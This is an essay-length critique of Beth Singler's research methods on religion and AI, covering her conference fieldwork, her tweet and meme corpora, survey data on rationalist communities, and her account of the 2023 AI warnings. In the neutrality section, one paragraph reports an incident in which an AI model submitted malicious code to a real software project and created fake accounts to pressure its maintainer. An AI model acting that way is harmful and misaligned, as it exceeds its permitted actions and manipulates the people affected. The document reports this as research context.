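On the first day of the conference, the society grouped the audience by how much they knew about its aims. Singler joined the complete newcomers' group and took the role of one, although she had studied these ideas before. She told the group that their search for the ultimate ground of "the good" sounded like religious talk of a deity as the foundation of existence and morality. They strongly denied it, but she still concluded that transhumanists draw on religious language and framing, "perhaps unconsciously".

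An anthropologist is entitled to disagree with the people she studies. Someone's denial is good evidence of how they understand their own project, but weaker evidence of where its ideas came from. Singler's informants did something similar in her earlier fieldwork, when several diagnosed her as an Indigo Child and she declined the identity.

Because of the word "unconsciously", nothing the participants said could count against Singler's reading. If they had agreed with her, they would have confirmed it, and when they disagreed, she could say that they were unaware of the influence. The support for her reading therefore has to come from something other than their statements.

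The resemblance alone doesn't provide that support. Plato wrote about a Form of the Good that makes everything else knowable, and Christian theologians later borrowed a great deal from him and his followers, which may be why talk about God sounds like moral philosophy. Students at a philosophy conference could easily have got the idea of an ultimate good from their own subject. Singler could have asked them what they had read, or compared them with philosophy students who have no interest in transhumanism. If both groups talk about the good in the same way, we can't learn anything specific about transhumanists from the resemblance.

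It would also help to know why the participants objected, but Singler reports their denial in half a sentence, without reasons. A participant who said the group would drop its rule if someone found a counterexample would be pointing to a real difference from faith in God, while merely calling religion stupid would be another example of the boundary making she found around the Basilisk. Singler came as a newcomer, so she heard how the society introduces itself to beginners, which may differ from how its members argue among themselves. She doesn't say whether the group knew she was a researcher.

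### Names and quotations

Singler withholds the names of the speakers, the society and the place. The conference was not fully public, since the organisers had some control over who heard about it and how people got tickets. She also leaves out the names of people who posted online, except Yudkowsky, who publishes on these subjects and is the public face of an organisation.

These are sensible choices, but she quotes the tweets word for word. If a tweet is still online, anyone can search for its text and find the account that posted it. In its 2020 ethical guidelines, the Association of Internet Researchers asks researchers to decide such questions case by case, even when posts are public. They should consider what the writers expected, how sensitive the subject is, and what harm might follow if someone traced the writers.

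By that standard, quoting a joke about a robot carries little risk. A remark about whether to have children is more personal, and a paraphrase would have been safer. Singler's account of the conference has a similar weakness, because she prints the exact size of the Facebook group and some of E's distinctive phrases. She could have rounded the number and reworded the phrases without losing anything important. Paraphrase does have a drawback when the subject is irony or religious language, since the exact words are the evidence and other scholars need them to check her reading.

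Naming Yudkowsky, though easy to defend, makes him almost the only person from the forum whom readers hear from directly, so a large and quarrelsome community looks like his following.

### What a lurker misses

An observer who reads a forum without taking part sees only what its members post, and most post little. In the 2023 LessWrong survey, 42% of respondents had never written a post or a comment. These respondents may agree with the most prominent threads, ignore them, or find them embarrassing.

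Much of the community's life also happens away from the forum, in private chats, workplaces and shared houses. In the same survey, 27% said meeting other members in person was at least sometimes part of their everyday life, and 16% had dated someone they met through the community. About 18% had been to a rationalist "Secular Solstice", a winter gathering with songs and speeches. The Solstice is an obvious place to look for implicit religion, and an anthropologist could attend one, but Singler doesn't mention it in the article.

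The 2016 survey is also old, though newer ones give a similar picture.

| Survey | People who took part | Average age | Male at birth | No religious views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3,083 | 28 | 83.5% | 84.2% |
| 2023 | 558 | 30.5 | 89.3% | 91.2% |
| 2024 | 279 | 32 | 91.6% | 88.7% |

The last column counts atheists and agnostics for 2023 and 2024. All the respondents volunteered, and the recent samples are small, so the changes may mean little. LessWrong's *Surveys*, a list of polls that users have run, includes a December 2025 census but not its results. None of these surveys can describe the people who argued about the Basilisk in 2010, many of whom may have left before 2016.

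Even insiders can misjudge their own communities. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* compares what effective altruists think with what they expect other effective altruists to think. Respondents predicted that the community would favour longtermism, but their own views were spread fairly evenly and leaned slightly negative. An outsider who judges a community by its most visible posts can make the same mistake, and has fewer contacts there who could correct them. A similar caution applies to readers of Astral Codex Ten, the successor to Slate Star Codex. *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* reports that in 2025, 26% of them were somewhat worried about AI, while 35% were not very worried or not worried at all.

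Other observers have got closer to their subjects by talking to them. For *The Seeker's Game*, a set of vignettes about effective altruists in Berkeley, the writer formally interviewed fewer than ten people and talked more casually with around 30. Most of them had some involvement in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Everyone in the vignettes agreed to their publication. The writer tells readers that some experiences were chosen because they might be typical and others because they were surprising. Singler's article would be easier to evaluate if she had said which of her two cases she thought was typical, and what she thought it was typical of.

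Interviews can also change an observer's idea of who matters. In Asterisk's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, several interviewees say that the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long essay series, provide the raw material for a cult. The article's author agrees that the essays promise too much, but adds that Yudkowsky has shown little interest in running a cult and has stayed out of efforts to build the community. A lurker would have trouble discovering that because Yudkowsky is so prominent on the forum.

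The journalist Jasmine Sun has had closer contact with Silicon Valley's AI circles than Singler, attending their parties and conferences and interviewing people off the record. In a podcast that Qureshi wrote up, Sun describes a man who thought superintelligent AIs would be more worth preserving than humans, but says she doesn't think this belief is common in the AI laboratories. Singler doesn't estimate in her article how common the beliefs she describes are. But anyone can read a LessWrong thread and dispute her interpretation of it, which isn't possible with an off-the-record conversation.

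Singler's later interview with Yudkowsky shows how much a direct question can add to observation. Her 2019 article lists science fiction as a recurring feature of online despair about AI, but notes that philosophical argument dominates on LessWrong. Yudkowsky told her that he had no interest in films like *The Terminator*, which gave her a further reason to distinguish the forum from the people joking about killer robots on Twitter.

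### Neutrality and the pause letter

In the 2019 article, Singler follows methodological agnosticism and leaves open whether AI is dangerous. Singler and Eiviler combine this agnosticism with a "hermeneutic of suspicion", the habit of asking what interests and assumptions lie behind a statement. The two are compatible if a researcher is equally suspicious of everyone, and Singler and Eiviler do question both the technology industry's talk of "disruption" and warnings of extinction. But they also write that their tools can "defuse" incendiary accounts of AI that distract from immediate ethical concerns, and they can't decide which accounts to defuse without already having a view about which dangers are real.

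Their history of the 2023 warnings has more wrong with it than the confusion of two documents. They write that Yudkowsky's *Time* article was a response to calls for a pause that included the sentence about the "risk of extinction". The order of events rules that out:

- On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.
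- On 29 March, Yudkowsky responded to that letter in *Time*. He said he had not signed it because it asked for too little.
- On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on extinction.

Singler and Eiviler also mistakenly name Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Bill Gates as signatories of the "pause letter", when the three men actually signed the May statement.

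By merging the documents, the two scholars apply the charge of "criti-hype" to both the AI executives and the people trying to restrain them. There is reason to be suspicious of warnings from Altman and Hassabis, because they lead organisations that build AI and might benefit from making their products sound immensely powerful. But the March letter asked organisations like theirs to stop, and Yudkowsky wanted governments to make them stop.

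When Singler wrote her 2019 article, she could still look for fear of AI in particular groups. By late 2026, governments and AI laboratories were arguing about it in public. Qiushi (November 2026), the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned in "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?" that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Part of the argument is now about what AI systems have already done. "Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident" (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) describes a July 2026 test in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. A researcher can't find everyone who holds such fears by choosing a forum. Setting aside whether the fears are justified also means setting aside incidents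 like this one, which are among the reasons people give for them.

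## Tweets, memes and online answers: how she gathers and reads a corpus

In three studies, Singler starts from a phrase, a kind of picture or a question rather than from a group, and collects examples wherever people have posted them. This means she doesn't have to treat one forum as representative of a community, but her results depend heavily on what she searches for.

### Blessed by the algorithm

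The best documented of these studies is her 2020 article on the phrase "blessed by the algorithm". Singler found the article's 181 tweets through TweetDeck, a dashboard for reading and searching Twitter. They average about three a month over the five years to October 2019, and she says the phrase is not common. She looked only at English tweets and makes no claim about which countries they came from. Coding the tweets by hand, she identified seven types; 162 tweets fit one type each and 19 fit two.

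| Type | Tweets of this type only | Tweets shared with another type | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success or failure of content | 31 | 9 | Someone is amazed that a YouTube video has reached 10,000 views |
| Recommendations | 19 | 10 | Spotify's daily mixes are often bad, but today's are perfect |
| Gig-economy work | 33 | 3 | A driver for the ride-hailing company Lyft has had a great day |
| Abstract | 54 | 1 | "Today, I have been blessed by the algorithm" |
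| Specific religious elements | 15 | 11 | Computer monitors are "the new altars" |
| Negative | 7 | 3 | Someone misses the days when a YouTube channel could grow without a blessing |
| Science fiction | 3 | 1 | Someone links the phrase to the rogue computer in the film *I, Robot* |

Each of the 19 mixed tweets appears twice in the third column. In the published PDF, the count of 33 gig-economy tweets looks like 337 because footnote number 7 comes right after it.

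By this count, 26 tweets (14%) contain something religious beyond the phrase itself, such as an altar or praying hands. The true figure is probably a little higher. Singler presents two tweets with religious imagery as negative, one about "the algorithm gods" and one about a deal with the devil, but her table lists only one tweet as both negative and religious. She must have coded the other without its religious element, and she doesn't explain why.

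The other 155 or so tweets are religious only in that they contain the word "blessed", and they had to contain it for her to find them. She therefore can't use the corpus to measure how often people use religious language about algorithms. To learn that, she would have to collect tweets about "the algorithm" in general and count how many use any religious words. English speakers also say "blessed" when they mean lucky, so the word is weak evidence of any belief.

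The same problem affects her comparison with "cursed by the algorithm", which appeared in only seven tweets over the same period. Singler concludes that people who use the "blessed" phrase mostly imagine a benevolent, though perhaps capricious, AI. But people angry with YouTube can complain in many ways without mentioning a curse, and her search would have missed those complaints.

Singler's largest category, the abstract tweets, is large partly because she read each tweet on its own. She notes that 32 of them responded to tweets that did have a subject. Of the tweets they responded to, 24 were about the success or failure of content, seven were about recommendations, and one was about both. If we classify the responses by those subjects, the number of tweets about content rises from 40 to 65, or 36% of the corpus. The phrase then seems less mysterious, since people often used it when a post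 had done well or badly.

### One driver and 33 comments

In March 2018 Keith Coleman, a vice-president at Twitter, tweeted that a Lyft driver had told him, "Today has been great. I've been blessed by the algorithm." Coleman added that he had an "eerie feeling" people would increasingly describe their days this way. His tweet was the most popular in the corpus, and it caused a spike in the monthly tweet count, followed by a tail of later responses.

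According to one of Singler's footnotes, all 33 tweets in the gig-economy category were retweets of Coleman's tweet with comments added. So the category shows how people on Twitter reacted to one anecdote, but is little evidence of how gig workers talk. The driver is the only worker in it whose own experience we know about, and we have his words second-hand. Singler suggests that drivers may feel the algorithm has a will of its own because they can't see how it assigns jobs. This is plausible, but she would need to ask drivers to find out whether it's true.

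The spike also affects what the total means. A researcher who wants to know how many people came up with the phrase independently should count Coleman's tweet and the 33 comments as one occasion. But the comments are the right material for studying how a phrase spreads, and Singler's "internet event" works best as a field site for that kind of study.

Singler compares the tweets with ways of winning a god's favour, borrowing the question "how do we move a god?" from the religion scholar Randall Reed. Several of her answers each rest on a single quoted tweet. The one about money says that Trident chewing gum's Facebook updates will be blessed because Trident can pay. Facebook does sell companies a larger audience, so the tweet is both a joke about religion and an accurate description of advertising.

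### From jokes to the Turing Church

Singler knows that many of the tweets are jokes. She says the corpus contains parody, metaphor and real claims about how the world works, and that readers move between them. She does not separate these in her seven types, so we can't tell how many people she thought were serious.

She argues that jokes can still matter, as they did for Jediism. She sees something similar here on a small scale, since one tweet prompted a longer conversation that made more people aware of the phrase. She also argues that new religious movements centred on AI build on widespread talk of this kind and gain legitimacy from it.

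Her main example is the Turing Church, whose nearest thing to a book of doctrine is Giulio Prisco's *Tales of the Turing Church* (2018). Prisco offers two models of God. A "Natural God" emerges from intelligent life within the universe and gradually gains complete mastery of space and time. A "Sysop" God, named after the systems operator of a computer network, runs our universe as a simulation. Singler thinks the algorithm of the tweets is closer to the Natural God, because only one tweet recommends giving thanks to the simulation. But the algorithm in the tweets recommends songs, a much smaller power than mastery of space and time.

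Yudkowsky came up with the idea of a Sysop, and some futurists objected to calling it a god. Mitchell Howe argued in 2002 that a Sysop would expect no worship, take no credit for creating the universe and take orders from mortals. Prisco and Howe could imagine much the same machine and disagree about whether it was divine, which suggests that a machine's powers don't by themselves lead people to see it as a god.

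Singler doesn't show anyone in the Turing Church citing the tweets, or jokes like them, so the legitimation argument lacks a link that the Jedi study had. Prisco seems to look for legitimacy elsewhere. He draws on Mormon ideas of humans becoming gods, quotes *Zen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance* on the Buddha, and suggests using existing religions as "viral vectors" for new ideas. By 2023 Singler still knew of no AI religion that used the phrase "blessed by the algorithm". She thought open talk of AI gods might encourage people to use it, but called this "merely conjecture".

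### Four critics and a reply

In 2023 the Brazilian journal *Debates do NER* published the article in Portuguese with comments from four scholars and a response from Singler. Kołodziejska (2023), a sociologist at the University of Warsaw, made the most direct criticism of Singler's method. In *Comentário de Kołodziejska a Singler*, she objected that Singler explains little in the article about how she designed and grouped her codes. Kołodziejska also wanted the whole discussions that the tweets came from to be classified by emotional tone, a method called sentiment analysis.

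Singler accepted that the thin account of her coding was a weakness. She said she had formed her approach in earlier research and had given the material more space without quite deciding to. She called the request for sentiment analysis fair but said that not every tweet suited it, and that some tweets had no background to report because people were just broadcasting a thought. That is true of some tweets, but she had found the background for 32 of the abstract ones and could have used it in her coding. A second coder would also have helped by showing readers how often two people put the same tweet in the same category.

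Kołodziejska's objection about irony is harder to answer. People who find a bargain in a second-hand shop sometimes say that the "thrift gods" have blessed them, but hardly any believe that a god arranged it. She asks what makes the tweets about algorithms different. A master's student had similarly told Singler after a talk that if someone says your jeans are "really blessing you", nobody concludes that the speaker worships jeans.

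Singler replied that we know what jeans do, but people are unsure what AI is, and this uncertainty encourages them to use religious language. She thought the thrift gods supported her case, because people have long explained luck by the favour of gods. But if thrift-shop jokes also count as a continuation of religion, the tweets no longer show anything special about AI.

Singler and Eiviler later answered differently, arguing that algorithms now help to decide matters of money, health and war, while the thrift gods do not shape anyone's life. This is a good reason to care more about algorithms than about thrift shops, but it doesn't show that the people who tweeted, many of them about a playlist, meant anything more by "blessed".

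Kołodziejska also suggests that the religious language may not last. People spoke of the internet in utopian and even theistic terms in the 1990s, but did so less once it became ordinary. Singler doubts that most people understand the internet even now, and argues that AI differs because companies present it as an individual we can talk to. Researchers could test the two views by tracking religious language about chatbots as people get used to them.

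In *Reaching Through the Cloud*, Jacob Boss (2023) of Indiana University found no sign of what the sociologist Émile Durkheim called collective effervescence, the shared excitement of a group that gathers around something sacred and comes away feeling stronger. The blessings in the tweets are extra views, pleasant songs and good fares, and the people who receive them compete with each other. Singler had wondered whether the self-styled experts who teach YouTubers to please the algorithm might be its priests. Boss thinks they are closer to Durkheim's magicians, who have clients rather than a congregation.

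Singler answered that the line between priest and magician is less sharp than this, since priests also make offerings hoping to get something. She conceded that she had seen more ritual and community among deliberately founded AI religions than in the tweets, but she still places both on one spectrum. Nothing in the tweets themselves meets Bailey's standard for implicit religion.

Carly Machado, an anthropologist at the Federal Rural University of Rio de Janeiro, thought the frame was too Christian. In *A New Updating of Religion?* (2023), she asked what Singler would have found if she had started from other religions, or from Afrofuturism and indigenous futurism. Singler pointed to her other work, including a volume she co-edited with chapters on Islam, Hinduism and Buddhism. She also defended the frame, saying that people mostly imagine the algorithm as a single god and that many of them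 have a Christian background. But in her 2020 article Singler had emphasized the plural "algorithm gods", and an English-only search makes a Christian background more likely.

Machado also describes a case that would be a better test than anything in the corpus. Researchers who study work told her about evangelical Christians on the outskirts of Brazilian cities who find jobs through apps. After periods of unemployment, they speak of the app's "blessing", which "fell from the sky". They believe in a God who blesses, so they may mean the word literally. An interviewer could ask them whether the blessing comes from the app or from God through the app, but Singler can't ask that when she has only a tweet to read.

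Evolvi made the friendliest comment on the method, admiring Singler for closely studying an "extremely small sample" when many researchers prefer big data. She argues that a post can be culturally important even if few people share it. This is a fair defence of the typology, since a few dozen tweets can show several ways of using a phrase. But Evolvi also says that the mere use of "blessed" suggests people are willing to connect algorithms with divine power, perhaps unconsciously, and the thrift gods are an objection to that claim as well.

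### Repeating the search

In the same reply, Singler worried about her own effect on the material. She had talked and written about the phrase so much that there were now more tweets containing it, "because some of them have come from me". The 2020 corpus is largely free of this problem because she collected it before the article appeared. A new corpus would have to leave out her own tweets and discussion of her work, but some people will have picked up the phrase from her without knowing it.

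Because of her reputation, people also send Singler material she hasn't searched for. She says that every week she receives examples of what the senders believe are "spiritual artificial consciousnesses" they have met through chatbots. These messages could lead to valuable interviews, but they come from people who want a scholar of religion to see them.

The search has also become harder to repeat. In 2023 Twitter, now X, ended free research access to its data and put TweetDeck behind a subscription, and users have deleted tweets and closed accounts since 2019. Someone who ran the same search today and found 150 tweets from those five years couldn't tell whether Singler had miscounted or 31 tweets had disappeared. A stored list of the tweets' ID numbers would help a little, but it couldn't recover deleted ones.

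### Hands that almost touch

When Evolvi asked how this approach would work on visual platforms such as Instagram and TikTok, Singler pointed to a study she published in 2020 on what she calls the AI Creation Meme. These pictures rework Michelangelo's *Creation of Adam*, usually with a human hand and a robotic or digital hand almost touching. She collected 79 of them, 76 from Google image searches for "artificial intelligence" and "artificial intelligence touching". She had come across the other three elsewhere, including one on the European Commission's website.

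Including "touching" in the search favours pictures of contact, which in practice often means hands, and Singler then kept the pictures that fitted the meme. She doesn't say how many each search produced or how many other pictures she passed over. The 76 pictures therefore show that the meme is easy to find if you look for it, but not what share of AI pictures use it. She could have measured that share by searching for "artificial intelligence" alone and counting how many of the first few hundred results used the meme.

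In 53 of the pictures (67%) the AI's hand is on the left, where Michelangelo put Adam, and in the other 26 it is on the right, in God's place. If designers had chosen sides by tossing a coin, a split at least this uneven would occur only about three times in a thousand, so they may prefer to show humans as the creators. But the pictures are not independent, because designers copy each other and one photograph appears twice, the second time as a mirror image. Singler first attributes the variation to aesthetics, though later in the article she is tempted to see a hint that technology also creates us. If the side is only a matter of layout, the split does not show who people think is creating whom.

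Almost half of the pictures (38) came from sites that sell stock images, and many of the rest illustrated articles on technology and business. An editor who needs a picture for an article about AI in accounting may choose this one because it is cheap and readers will recognise it. Singler takes its popularity as evidence that religious imagery persists in places where people think of themselves as secular. The pictures support that, but they don't show what the editors or their readers believe. She cites a survey of 218 visitors to the Sistine Chapel about the original fresco, and a similar survey about the robot version would be easy to run.

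Counting works better for describing what the pictures contain. Apart from one woman in the mirrored photograph, every human hand in the set looked male and white to Singler. Whatever the designers intended, the pictures repeatedly show readers one kind of person representing humanity.

### Will AI create a religion?

Members of the public often asked Singler at her talks whether AI will create a religion. In response, Singler (2023), in *Will AI Create a Religion?*, gathers answers from what people have written online and elsewhere, including Isaac Asimov's 1941 story "Reason", in which robots develop a religion.

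In their later summary, Singler and Eiviler list three kinds of "no" and nine kinds of "yes", and say that this shows a preponderance of positive answers. But the list shows only that people said yes in more ways. It doesn't show how many people gave each answer, so most could have said no. They also notice that nearly all the answers are very certain, and attribute this to how people offer opinions online. Someone who has no idea whether AI will create a religion is unlikely to post an answer.

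The list is more useful for showing how people reasoned. One group says that AI will never create a religion because religion comes from a lack of intelligence. Another also blames religion on a lack of intelligence, but expects AI to create one because it will be just like us. A yes-or-no poll would have hidden that the two groups agree about religion and disagree about AI.

### A larger corpus with the same problem

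Cheres, Groza and colleagues (2026) have since studied religious talk about AI on a larger scale. For *Prompts and Prayers*, they collected 2,051 texts from six Reddit forums, including r/singularity and r/Christianity, compared with Singler's 181 tweets. They used a language model, Llama 3 8B, to extract the "religious or spiritual points" from each post, which produced 7,857 short statements. The software then repeatedly merged the most similar statements, with the model summarising each pair, until it had 29 trees of related ideas. The researchers labelled the main clusters with parts of a religion, such as prophets, rituals and life after death.

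The larger corpus doesn't solve the problem with the word "blessed". The team found the posts by searching for phrases such as "AI god", "worship AI" and "pray to AI", and then told the model to look for religious points. Most of the searches would have found religious language whatever people on Reddit generally think, yet Cheres and colleagues cite the users' own religious language as confirmation that they did not impose a religious framing. Other search phrases were not religious, such as "I talk to ChatGPT every day", which counted towards the theme of prayer and ritual.

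Irony is a difficulty here too. The researchers describe one user as "perhaps ironically" offering to serve an "AI Goddess", and say that others joke about being polite to chatbots so that the machines will spare them. They still conclude that new belief systems are developing around AI. Singler draws more modest conclusions from the tweets she collected, and she prints many of them, so readers can judge whether someone was joking. To check one of the researchers' 29 themes against what people said on Reddit, a reader would have to work back through several layers of summaries, all written by the model.
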